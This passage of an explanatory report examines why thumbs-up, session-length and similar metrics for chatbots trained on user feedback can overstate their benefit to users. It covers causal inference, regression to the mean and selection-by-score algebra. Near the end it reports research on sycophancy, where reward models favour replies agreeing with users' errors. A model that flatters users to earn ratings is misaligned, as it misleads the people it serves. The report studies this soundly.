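# Why metrics from chatbots trained on user feedback can overstate their effect on users

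## Chatbots that learn from their users, and the numbers used to judge them

Many chatbots built on large language models keep changing after release. The companies that run them collect signals from users, such as thumbs-up ratings, emoji reactions and return visits, and train later versions to get more of them. Engineers often do this by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. A chatbot or assistant trained this way is called a reinforcement-tuned dialogue agent. Companies also use the signals to judge whether a new version serves people better than the old one. Training raises these signals directly, so they can rise even when users are no better off, or are worse off.

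### One turn of the loop

Meta has published an unusually full account of such a process. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company developed the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model went through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. After launch, one turn of the loop ran roughly like this:

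1. People chat with the current version. Meta logs the conversations along with what users do next, for instance whether they write again within ten minutes or tap a thumbs-up.
2. Meta filters the logs for privacy and safety, thins out near-duplicates, and caps any single character at 3% of the conversations. Paid annotators compare pairs of replies and mark the more engaging one.
3. Engineers train reward models on the annotators' choices and on the users' behaviour. A reward model is a second model that predicts the feedback a reply would get.
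4. Engineers tune the chatbot against those predictions. In one step, candidate models write several replies to a real user's message, the reward model scores them, and the best reply becomes a training example if its score clears a threshold. Reinforcement learning follows.
5. Chance assigns about a tenth of the traffic to the new version and another tenth to the old one. After a week Meta compares how much the two groups engage. Once the company deploys a new version, logging begins again.

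The goal throughout was engagement, which Meta measured in two ways. "Breadth" is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged at all. "Depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Neither measure is identical to the signals in step 3, but training a model to get users to send another message within ten minutes is very close to training it to increase depth.

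OpenAI has used the same kind of user feedback to train ChatGPT and to evaluate it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal for an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. These ratings are also among the results it checks in the small A/B test it runs before a release, an experiment that randomly assigns live users to different versions. Some feedback loops are much faster than Meta's, which took weeks or months. The coding assistant Cursor has completed one in about five hours.

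The idea is older than these products. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated its partner's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, based partly on their latest message. If the estimate was above 0.5, the partner's message became a new example for the bot to imitate. If it was below 0.5, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said, and the answer also became training data. The partners were crowdworkers, and the bot learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The design is relevant here because the system's own estimate of how well it was doing determined what it learned from each conversation.

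### Policy, reward and reward model

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic terms. At each decision time *t*, an agent observes a state *S<sub>t</sub>*, picks an action *A<sub>t</sub>* and receives a reward *R<sub>t</sub>*, a number that represents what the designer wants. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the policy is the trained language model, which makes some replies more probable than others. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that replies with high rewards become more likely and replies with low rewards become less likely.

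In the textbook version, the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time, *r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …, where *γ* is a number of at most 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Nie and colleagues hold the earlier conversation fixed and optimise only the last response, so they don't have to simulate whole conversations. As a result, whatever a reply does to the user next week has no direct influence on its reward.

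Training needs scores for a huge number of replies that no person has ever read, and the reward model supplies them. For the annotators' comparisons, Nie and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests. Each reply *y* gets a score *r*(*y*), and the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))</sup>).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. For user behaviour, trained classifiers estimate how likely an event, such as a thumbs-up, is to follow a given reply.

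Both kinds of model make forecasts, and a good forecast can be useless as a guide to action. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of yellow fingertips, which may predict gum disease because smokers have them, although scrubbing the fingers would not help the gums. Similarly, a reward model might predict thumbs-ups almost perfectly while its scores are unrelated to whether the advice worked.

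### Annotators and users

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the established method, relies on paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that these annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. The researchers train on both annotators' ratings and a signal from users themselves, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction.

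Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, trusted user feedback less because these signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The team could control the quality and composition of the annotators' data, so it used annotators' preferences as the main reward. It tried five user signals and ended up using two, continued chats and thumbs-ups, to select training examples.

Annotators judging a logged conversation also usually have no history with the chatbot, while a user may have talked to it every day for months and may have picked up from it some of the standards by which they now rate it. This is a reason to prefer annotators as judges, but a limited one, because an annotator who picks the more engaging of two replies doesn't find out what happened to the person who asked.

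### What each signal is supposed to show

| Signal | What the company records | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A tap on a rating button | The reply was helpful, or something went wrong |
| Emoji reaction | A heart or similar mark on a reply | The reply struck an emotional chord |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two replies the user picks | The chosen reply is better |
| Follow-up message | Whether the user writes again, and in what tone | Interest, or a complaint about the last reply |
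| Session length | Messages or minutes per visit | The user finds the chat worthwhile |
| Return visits | Whether the user is back the next day, week or month | The chatbot is useful enough to come back to |
| Accepted edits | Whether a programmer keeps the suggested code | The suggestion was right |
| Resolution rate | The share of support chats that end without a further request for help | The customer's problem is solved |

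The readings in the right-hand column are assumptions, and companies don't agree on all of them. Nie and colleagues treat a further message within ten minutes as a sign of "engaging and satisfactory content". OpenAI writes in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that the company watches return visits instead. Both positions make sense for their products, since people open a companion character for the conversation and a tax assistant to finish their taxes. But five extra messages look much the same in a count whether the user is enjoying the chat or asking the same question for the fifth time. Return visits are ambiguous too, because people also come back out of habit.

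Resolution rate also affects what some vendors charge. *Autonomous Resolution*, a help page from the support chatbot vendor Intercom, separates "hard" resolutions, which usually require the customer to confirm that the issue is settled, from "soft" ones, where the customer leaves without asking for more help. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's forum, an Intercom customer writing as bosbeest asked the company to improve how it assumes that an issue is resolved. Intercom replied that it bills for a resolution when the user gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help, a definition that can include users who give up in disgust.

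### What it means for a chatbot to have an effect

Whether a chatbot helps someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, set out the usual notation, known as potential outcomes. For a given person, *Y*(1) is the outcome with the treatment, here the chatbot, and *Y*(0) is the outcome for that same person at that same time without it. The causal effect is the difference, *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). An invented case:

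With the chatbot, Maya scores 68 on her statistics exam, so *Y*(1) = 68. Without it, she would have scored 72, so *Y*(0) = 72.

The effect on Maya is −4 marks, and it would still be −4 if she had given every explanation a thumbs-up. Nobody can observe both her mark with the chatbot and her mark without it, because she sits the exam once. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Researchers instead compare a group of people who have the chatbot with a group who don't. Assigning people at random makes the comparison fair, because the two groups are then similar on average.

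The notation also works for comparing two versions of a chatbot, with *Y*(1) for the new one and *Y*(0) for the old. This comparison doesn't show whether either version is better than no chatbot, since the new one can beat the old while both leave people worse off than having none. Thumbs-up rates can only help compare versions. Someone without a chatbot has no replies to rate, so the thumbs-up rate has no *Y*(0) when the alternative is no chatbot.

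### Endogeneity

Without random assignment, analysts often fit a line such as *y* = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *e*. Here *y* might be an exam mark and *x* the weekly hours a student spends with a chatbot, while *e* collects every other influence on the mark. Analysts read the slope *β*<sub>1</sub> as the effect of one more hour. Antonakis, Bendahan and colleagues (2010) explain in *On Making Causal Claims* that the fitted slope does not give this effect when *x* is endogenous, meaning that it correlates with *e*. The term can also describe a chatbot's metrics, which are partly determined by the chatbot itself or by unmeasured causes of the outcome. Antonakis and colleagues list five sources of endogeneity, including measurement error. Three of the five matter most for chatbots.

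A common cause of chatbot use and high scores can make the chatbot look more effective than it is. Suppose motivated students use the chatbot more and also score higher, and the analyst has no measure of motivation. If each point of motivation adds *β*<sub>2</sub> marks, and each extra hour of use is associated with *γ* extra points of motivation, the fitted slope of marks on hours will approach *β*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*γ* as the sample grows, where *β*<sub>1</sub> is the chatbot's true effect per hour. If the chatbot does nothing (*β*<sub>1</sub> = 0), a point of motivation is worth 2 marks and *γ* is 0.5, the data will show a gain of one mark per hour. A larger sample makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias, even when a company has data from millions of conversations.

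Causation can also run in both directions. Lonely people may use a companion chatbot more often, and heavy use may make them more or less lonely. Researchers can't tell from the correlation between use and loneliness alone how much each effect contributes. Tuning a chatbot by reinforcement learning on user ratings adds another two-way link, because its replies influence the ratings, which then shape its later replies.

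Selection is another source of bias. Antonakis and colleagues mainly use the term for people choosing their own treatment, as when the keenest students sign up for a tutoring bot. It also covers bias from who ends up in the data. In *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, selection bias arises when the treatment and the outcome, or things correlated with them, both affect who is in the sample.

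This could happen even in a randomised test with Meta's depth metric, because it averages only over users who engaged. If five of ten users on the old version chat for 60 minutes a week and the other five chat for 10, average depth is 35 minutes. If ten similar users get a new version that makes the light users stop chatting, average depth rises to 60 minutes, even though nobody chats for longer. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both metrics together, as Meta does.

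### In-loop metrics and outside outcomes

All this is harder because the setting a chatbot works in isn't fixed. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument and distinguishes three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, the model adjusts its next reply to the conversation so far. In behaviour feedback, data from use changes the model itself, as when engineers retrain it on ratings. In exogenous feedback, the chatbot changes the world around it. The paper's examples are web search and writing, which dialogue agents had already begun to change. This can happen even if nobody updates the model. This year's chatbots will help form the questions and expectations of next year's users, so a company that compares the two years' ratings is comparing ratings from users with different expectations.

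Gilbert and colleagues want developers to maintain a public document that separates the metrics they optimise or tune on from those they only monitor. They ask whether Meta judges BlenderBot 3, its 2022 chatbot, by metrics such as conversation length or the ratio of negative to positive feedback, and how often the company will retrain it.

Their division is useful but not enough for a causal question, because a company can monitor a number without training on it and still compute it from the same chats. This report therefore separates in-loop metrics from outside outcomes. An in-loop metric is a number computed from the same interactions, and often the same signals, that the system is trained or selected on. Thumbs-up rates, session length and soft resolutions are in-loop metrics if the company trains on them or uses them to choose between versions. An outside outcome is a result for the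 user, measured apart from the chat, that plays no part in training or selecting the model. Examples are Maya's exam mark and a record of whether a support customer had to phone the next day about the same fault. The label depends on how people use the number. If the maker of a tutoring bot starts using students' exam marks to choose between versions, those marks are no longer an outside outcome for that bot.

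## Why usage logs do not show a chatbot's effect on its users

Comparing users' moods before and after they started chatting does not show a support chatbot's effect, and neither does comparing heavy users with light ones. People's own circumstances influence when they chat, how much they chat and how they rate the replies. This problem remains even if the company has a complete log of conversations and an outside outcome for every user, such as the score on a monthly mood questionnaire.

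### A causal model of the loop

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each thing it affects. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, draw one for systems that recommend films or products. In their graph, a recommendation affects the ratings the system collects, the system re-estimates users' tastes from those ratings, and the new estimate determines the next recommendation. Users' true tastes, which nobody observes directly, affect every rating.

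A similar graph works for a chatbot. In week *t*, let *U<sub>t</sub>* be the user's state (mood, knowledge, motivation), most of which no log records. *A<sub>t</sub>* is the reply, *M<sub>t</sub>* an in-loop metric such as a thumbs-up, *Y<sub>t</sub>* a later outcome such as next month's questionnaire score, and *π<sub>t</sub>* the policy in force that week. The main arrows are:

- *U<sub>t</sub>* → *A<sub>t</sub>*: people write differently depending on how they are doing, and the reply depends on what they write.
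- *U<sub>t</sub>* → *M<sub>t</sub>* and *A<sub>t</sub>* → *M<sub>t</sub>*: the rating depends on both the person and the reply.
- *U<sub>t</sub>* → *Y<sub>t</sub>* and *A<sub>t</sub>* → *Y<sub>t</sub>*: so does the later outcome.
- *U<sub>t</sub>* → *U<sub>t+1</sub>* and *A<sub>t</sub>* → *U<sub>t+1</sub>*: a person's state carries over to the next week, and the reply may change it.
- *M<sub>t</sub>* → *π<sub>t+1</sub>* → *A<sub>t+1</sub>*: the company trains the next policy on the metric, and that policy writes the next replies.

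The effect of interest is the reply's effect on the outcome. The metric does not directly affect the outcome, since tapping thumbs-up does not change anyone's mood next month. The two correlate mainly because they share causes, including the user's state, and this makes the metric endogenous. For example, a cheerful person may tap thumbs-up more often and also score better next month, even if every reply was useless.

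Training can also create a misleading correlation. If the chatbot adapts to the people it talks to, users who were cheerful in week 1 and liked its jokes will get more jokes in week 2. Many of them will still be cheerful then, so jokes and good moods will appear together in the log whether or not jokes improve anyone's mood.

Some direct evidence suggests that feedback depends on the person as well as the reply. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of chats and found that the user messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than others. A company that used positive feedback to measure reply quality would therefore partly be measuring who was writing and what they asked for.

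### Why more data does not help

A log might show that people who used the chatbot have an average mood of 60, and people who didn't have an average of 50. There are at least two possible explanations. Everybody might be at 50 without the chatbot, with use adding 10 points. Or the chatbot might do nothing, and people whose mood was already 60 were more inclined to try it. Both would produce the same two averages, so no amount of this data can tell them apart. Statisticians say the effect is not identified.

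In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study how companies can compare language models using logs in which users chose the model themselves. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries highly, so a hidden preference affects both the choice and the score. They conclude that no such log is large enough to give a valid comparison without some randomisation. They prove that, under their assumptions, a company can make a valid comparison without the log if it runs a small experiment that assigns models at random and can rerun each model on stored prompts. Adding the log then makes the estimates more precise.

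The proof covers only single replies because it assumes that a user's hidden state has no influence on the output once the prompt and the model are fixed. This assumption fails in a conversation of many turns, where the user's state keeps influencing the replies through what the user writes.

A company's logs are more useful if they store everything the model read before replying, because the company can then tell why the model gave each reply. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) accept this principle in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, but show how easily ordinary engineering decisions can undermine it. In their simulation, a recommender uses two facts about each user for a day. The engineers then drop one fact for simplicity and retrain the model on that day's log. Because the dropped fact had influenced both the recommendations and the clicks, the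 retrained model picks worse recommendations and the click rate falls. It recovers a day later, when the training log comes from a system that no longer uses the fact. The same problem could arise if a chatbot reads notes on a user's past chats but the analyst's spreadsheet contains only the latest message. Even a perfect record of why the chatbot wrote a reply doesn't explain why the person opened the chat that day.

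### Before and after

People tend to open a support chat when they feel bad. Suppose mood averages 50 on some scale, people open the chat when they are at 35, and successive readings have a correlation of 0.6. If the average and the spread stay the same over time, and the next reading depends on the current one in a straight line, then the expected next reading is

50 + 0.6 × (35 − 50) = 41.

Mood rises by 6 points without any help because a reading of 35 reflects partly how the person usually feels and partly a bad day, which passes. This is regression to the mean. With an average *m*, a starting score *x* and a correlation *ρ* between the two readings, the expected gain without treatment is (1 − *ρ*)(*m* − *x*). If the chatbot has a true effect *τ*, a before-and-after comparison gives *τ* plus this gain. In the example, a chatbot that lowered mood by 4 points would appear to raise it by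 2.

The spontaneous gain rises from 1.5 points to 12 as the correlation between readings falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Readings taken months apart usually correlate less than those taken a day apart, so a longer follow-up can make a useless chatbot look better.

*Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes two ways this bias enters studies without a control group. Patients look for help when their symptoms peak, and researchers admit only people whose symptoms exceed a threshold. Both apply to *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of the mental health chatbot Ash. The 299 participants had answered advertisements, and each had scored at least 10 on a standard questionnaire for depression or anxiety. Ten weeks later, their depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations, a large change.

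Hull and colleagues acknowledge that without a control group, the improvement may reflect spontaneous recovery or a placebo effect. They point out that it was larger than the improvement other studies found in untreated or placebo groups, such as a placebo effect of 0.28 standard deviations for digital treatments. This makes it less likely that Ash had no effect. But how far scores fall on their own depends on who joins a study and how bad they feel when they join, so control groups from other studies can't show how much of the 0.93 improvement the chatbot caused.

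*An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being* (Inkster, Sarda and Subramanian, 2018) gives a rough idea of how much of users' improvement can be spontaneous. The researchers selected users of the Wysa app who had the worst possible score on a two-question depression screen. They expected regression to the mean, so they split the users by how much they used the app. The 21 "low users" opened it only on the days of the first and second questionnaires, which were at least two weeks apart. Their depression scores still fell by 3.52 points on a 27-point scale. The 108 "high users", who also opened the app at least once between those days, improved by 5.84 points. If the low users' improvement is a fair guide to what would have happened anyway, more than half of the high users' improvement was not due to the extra use.

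### Heavy and light users

The remaining gap of 2.32 points looks like the benefit of using Wysa more. It would be, if the two groups differed only in how much they used it. With *Y*(1) now standing for a person's outcome under heavy use and *Y*(0) for the outcome under light use, the average difference between heavy and light users is the sum of two parts:

- the effect on heavy users, which is the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) among them;
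- the difference in starting position, which is the average *Y*(0) of heavy users minus the average *Y*(0) of light users.

In an invented example, heavy users of a support chatbot end the month with a mood score of 52 and light users with 47, a gap of 5 points in favour of heavy use. But the heavy users are mostly people with steady routines, who would have scored 54 if they had chatted less. The gap is therefore the sum of a 7-point difference in starting position and a −2-point effect of heavy use. The log contains the 52 and the 47 but not the 54, which is needed to calculate the effect.

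Heavy users may differ from other users almost from the beginning. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 people through about 140,000 chatbot sessions. Users quickly settled into ways of writing to the chatbot, and how they explored it early on correlated strongly with whether they stayed. This is consistent with certain kinds of people becoming regular users, but good early experiences could also have caused people to stay.

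Feeling better can also lead people to use a chatbot more. Among the Ash users whose symptoms improved, Hull and colleagues found that those who engaged more had larger falls in depression and anxiety. Chatting may have helped, or people who were starting to feel better may have had more energy to chat, or found that the chatbot's advice suited them and kept going. The researchers treat engagement as a possible mechanism for future studies to investigate, which seems right.

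Analysts can estimate a chatbot's effect more accurately if they have a control group without it. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) studied lessons in which learners could ask a language model for feedback. The study predicted how many requests each learner in the control group would have made, then compared learners who asked for feedback with control-group learners who probably would have. The estimated gain was 0.10 standard deviations on the final test. This method removes the bias only to the extent that the prediction captures learners' real reasons for asking. A company that has only its users' logs can't use it because it has no control group.

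### A check at Twitter

The standard remedy is to measure how the groups differ and adjust for those differences. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022) tested this remedy at Twitter by comparing the adjusted estimates with the results of real experiments. They looked at four features: personalised push notifications, personalised emails, the algorithmic timeline, and a filter that hides low-quality notifications. Each comparison involved millions of users.

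In each experiment, some users were randomly assigned to a control group that never got the feature. The rest had it by default but could switch it off, and between 1% and 10% did. Dividing the average difference between the groups by the share who kept the feature gives its effect on those who kept it. For example, if the feature adds 1.9 minutes on average across the treatment group and 95% kept it, its effect on them is 2 minutes. This calculation assumes that the feature has no effect on people who switch it off.

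The researchers then set the control group aside and pretended to have only what a log normally contains, which is people who kept the feature and people who switched it off. They estimated the same effect in four ways:

1. They subtracted one group's average from the other's.
2. They matched people who agreed on three yes-or-no characteristics, such as having a profile picture.
3. They used twelve characteristics, including account age, number of followers and privacy settings, to predict what people who kept the feature would have done without it.
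4. They used the same twelve to give more weight to those people who had switched the feature off but otherwise resembled the people who kept it.

All four methods gave estimates with the wrong sign for the notifications, the emails and the timeline. Personalisation reduced the time people spent on Twitter according to the estimates from the logs, but increased it in the experiments. For the quality filter, the methods got the sign right but overstated the reduction in the blocking of strangers by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

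Analysts usually check the fourth method by seeing whether the weighted groups look alike on the measured characteristics. Here they did, almost throughout, and the answers were still wrong. The check can't detect differences in things that nobody measured. Milli and colleagues suggest that the people who change their settings may be "power users", who are on the platform a lot for other reasons, or people who prefer an unpersonalised feed and use Twitter more once they have it. They also argue that platforms give users choices partly because no model captures what each person wants, but adjusting for those choices requires such a model.

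The study doesn't show the size or direction of the bias for chatbots. Switching off a default is a different decision from seeking out a chatbot, and the outcomes were minutes and blocks, which are weak evidence of whether anyone was better off. But the study does show that an estimate can get the direction of an effect wrong even with data from millions of users and a reasonable set of adjustments.

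### When past behaviour decides the reply

Twitter's users chose their own settings. In a feedback loop the system is choosing too, on the basis of what users did before. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, ask when an outsider could still work out a platform's effect on its users without an experiment. They describe the loop with two equations:

*X<sub>t</sub>* = *f*(*X<sub>t−1</sub>*) + *g*(*A<sub>t−1</sub>*) + *ξ<sub>t</sub>*

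*A<sub>t</sub>* = *h*(*X<sub>t</sub>*) + *r*(*A<sub>t−1</sub>*)

*X* is user behaviour, such as hours of video watched, *A* is the platform's actions, such as its recommendations, and *ξ* stands for outside events. The functions *f*, *g*, *h* and *r* describe how strongly each of these depends on the others, and *g* is the effect that the outsider wants to know. This effect is hard to isolate because last week's behaviour is a common cause of last week's recommendations and this week's behaviour.

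Adjusting for last week's behaviour would solve this if people with the same past had received different recommendations, a condition called overlap. An algorithm that always responds to the same history in the same way violates overlap, because there is nobody to compare with. Adjusting for more of the past makes overlap less likely, since fewer people share a longer history. In a preprint of *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate this with avocado sales, using price as the equivalent of the platform's action. When they adjusted for one earlier period, each level of past demand occurred with both high and low prices, but when they adjusted for nine, 73 of 145 demand histories never occurred with a high price.

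Cheng and colleagues prove that the effect is nevertheless recoverable under certain assumptions:

- Only the recent past matters. This week's behaviour depends on last week's behaviour and the platform's last action, and on nothing earlier except through them.
- Outside shocks, such as unexpected news, move users' behaviour in two successive periods. The shocks are independent of each other and can push behaviour to any level.
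- The platform is responsive, so changes in behaviour carry through to its later actions and can produce the full range of them.

A companion chatbot might write more warmly to people who chat more, with some of that warmth carrying over from the week before. Ana and Ben both send 20 messages in week 2, but the chatbot is still a little cooler towards Ana because an exam kept her away in week 1. Across many such pairs, the difference in messages in week 3 gives the effect of warmth. This comparison relies on two shocks. The first, here the exam, makes the chatbot treat the two people differently, and the second brings people with different histories to the same 20 messages. With only one shock, a chatbot that follows a fixed rule could leave no such pairs. The 2023 preprint therefore advises auditors to use data from just after unexpected events.

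These assumptions are hard to believe for many chatbots. Ana's exam might still be affecting her in week 3, and a chatbot with a long memory may respond to something she wrote in spring. *X* also has to include everything about users that influences both the replies and their later behaviour, but moods are mostly missing from logs. The equations have to stay fixed over time, but reinforcement learning keeps changing how the chatbot responds. And if *X* is the number of messages, even a perfect estimate gives only the effect on the number of messages, which might be the wrong outcome to care about.

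Unlike a fixed rule, chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different replies. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses this variation to estimate how refusals affect users. He compares people whose request a model refused with people who sent the same model a nearly identical request and got an answer, and checks whether they write again. Overlap can fail here too. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, and its refusals were so predictable that too few comparable conversations remained for a precise estimate. Where the method works, it measures only whether people write again, not how they are doing a month later.

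### When the bias runs downward

Logs can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. When heavy users are compared with light users, the direction of the error depends on reasons for use that the logs don't record. The chatbot looks better than it is if motivated people use it more and would do better anyway, like the keen students in the earlier example. But if loneliness leads people to chat more and also lowers their mood, a companion chatbot that helps them can look harmful. Similarly, in three of the four comparisons at Twitter, features that increased use appeared to reduce it.

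The bias in before-and-after comparisons reverses when people start from a good position. In the earlier example, someone who opens the chat at a mood of 65 has an expected next reading of 59, an apparent loss of 6 points. *Real-World Effectiveness of Polymerized House-Dust-Mite Subcutaneous Immunotherapy up to 24 Months* found this pattern among patients treated for allergies. Symptom and medication scores fell by 37% on average among patients who began with the most severe scores, and rose by 156% among those who began with the mildest. A wellness chatbot offered to a whole workforce, most of whom feel fine, could likewise appear to make its users feel worse.

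In-loop metrics can also undervalue good replies. If longer sessions count as better, a support bot that fixes a printer in two messages scores lower than one that needs nine. Failed replies may also keep people in the chat. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, Kireyev found that users seemed more likely to write again after a refusal, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Of the non-empty messages after a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request.

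Unwelcome replies usually make users less likely to continue a conversation. In seven of the 13 cases that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. He also cites Stefan Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes on a site where users compare two models' replies, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a reply's win rate from 36% to 8%. Some of those refusals were surely right. Users may respond the same way to a chatbot that tells them their business plan won't work.

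Usage logs can exaggerate how much refusals drive users away. Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked. People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply.

A company can't count on the errors that lower a metric to cancel the ones that raise it, because the errors that lower it affect particular kinds of reply. If engineers train a model on a metric that undervalues quick fixes and honest bad news, the model produces fewer of both, and the metric rises because the replies have become worse.

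## When the training reward is also the measure of success

People tap thumbs-up on replies that help them, but also on replies that flatter them, cheer them up or say goodbye nicely. A company that trains a chatbot to earn more thumbs-ups will get more of all these replies. If it also judges the chatbot by thumbs-ups, it will count all of them as help. The size of this error can be worked out with simple algebra, as can the condition under which users end up worse off while the metric rises.

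### A score made of two parts

Let *M* be the score a reply gets, and split it in two:

*M* = *V* + *B*

*V* is the reply's value to the user, for instance what an explanation adds to Maya's exam mark, converted into the units of the score. *B* is everything else that affects the score, such as flattery, a warm tone or luck. The split requires no assumptions, since *B* is defined as *M* minus *V*.

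The simplest way to raise *M* is to have the model write *n* replies to the same message and keep the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-*n*. Meta picks training examples this way, so it is also a fair picture of one small step of training. Suppose that *V* and *B* vary from reply to reply along bell curves (formally, a joint normal distribution). The effect on *V* then follows in three steps:

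1. The highest of *n* draws from a bell curve lies on average *z<sub>n</sub>* standard deviations above the mean, where *z<sub>n</sub>* is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.87 for twenty. Keeping the best reply therefore raises *M* by *z<sub>n</sub>* × sd(*M*), where sd is the standard deviation.
2. A reply that scores one point higher on *M* is on average cov(*V*, *M*) / sd(*M*)² points higher on *V*. The covariance, cov, is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.
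3. Multiplying these gives the average change in *V*, which is *z<sub>n</sub>* × cov(*V*, *M*) / sd(*M*).

Suppose *V* and *B* are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. Then *M* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and the covariance of *V* and *M* is 1. Choosing the reply with the highest *M* out of four raises *M* by 1.46 and *V* by 0.73 on average. Users gain, but only half as much as the increase in the metric, because the other half comes from *B*.

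The overstatement grows with the spread of *B*. If *B* has a standard deviation of 3 and is still independent of *V*, the same selection raises *M* by 3.26 and *V* by 0.33, so only a tenth of the rise in *M* is value to the user.

### When the score rises and users lose

Now suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Replies that praise the plan please the user and help least, so *V* and *B* pull against each other. Let *V* have a standard deviation of 1, *B* a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation be −0.8. Then:

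- the covariance of *V* and *B* is −0.8 × 1 × 2 = −1.6;
- the variance of *M* is 1 + 4 − 3.2 = 1.8, so its standard deviation is 1.34;
- the covariance of *V* and *M* is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

Choosing the best of four replies raises *M* by 1.38 and lowers *V* by 0.46. Someone who sees only the metric can hardly tell this from the independent case, where *M* rose by 1.46 and users gained. More selection makes both changes larger. Choosing the best of twenty raises *M* by 2.51 and lowers *V* by 0.84.

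In general, *V* falls when its covariance with *M* is negative, which happens when

correlation of *V* and *B* < −sd(*V*) / sd(*B*).

So choosing by *M* harms users on average only if *B* varies more than *V* and the two have a strong enough negative correlation. If *B* varies twice as much as *V*, the correlation must be below −0.5. If *B* varies less than *V*, choosing by *M* always helps users on average, because harm would require a correlation below −1, which is impossible.

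These spreads and correlations are among possible replies to the same message, and are easy to confuse with those across conversations. Easy questions produce both good answers and happy users, so ratings and outcomes can be positively correlated across conversations even if, for any given question, the higher-rated reply is worse. A company that finds better outcomes in highly rated conversations could therefore be wrong to conclude that ratings are safe to train on.

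The condition also becomes easier to meet as chatbots improve. If every reply the model might write is about equally useful, *V* hardly varies, and even a mild conflict with *B* is enough for a reversal. The loss from one round of selection is then also small, because the best and worst replies differ little in value.

Real scores don't follow neat bell curves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version that doesn't need them. The change in any bounded quantity *g* under best-of-*n* is

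*n* × cov(*g*, *U*<sup>*n*−1</sup>),

where *U* is the share of the model's possible replies that score no higher than the one in question. With *n* = 4, a reply in the middle of the ranking gets a weight of 0.5³, or about 0.13, and one at the 90th percentile gets 0.73. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the very highest-scoring replies are good ones.

A similar formula holds for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When training is light, the direction of the change in *g* depends on the ordinary covariance between *g* and the reward. A few replies with extreme scores can reverse that direction when training is heavy. A company could therefore find that a little training on a signal helps users, then harm them by training harder on the same signal.

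Shapira and his co-authors studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* made a model agree with the error more often on those questions and less often on the rest. Using the same reward can thus help most users while misleading a large minority, and an average over all users would hide the harm.

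Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question rates the replies, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. They didn't test this. The conjecture matters for user feedback because a thumbs-up nearly always comes from the person who asked.

### One chatbot, several signals

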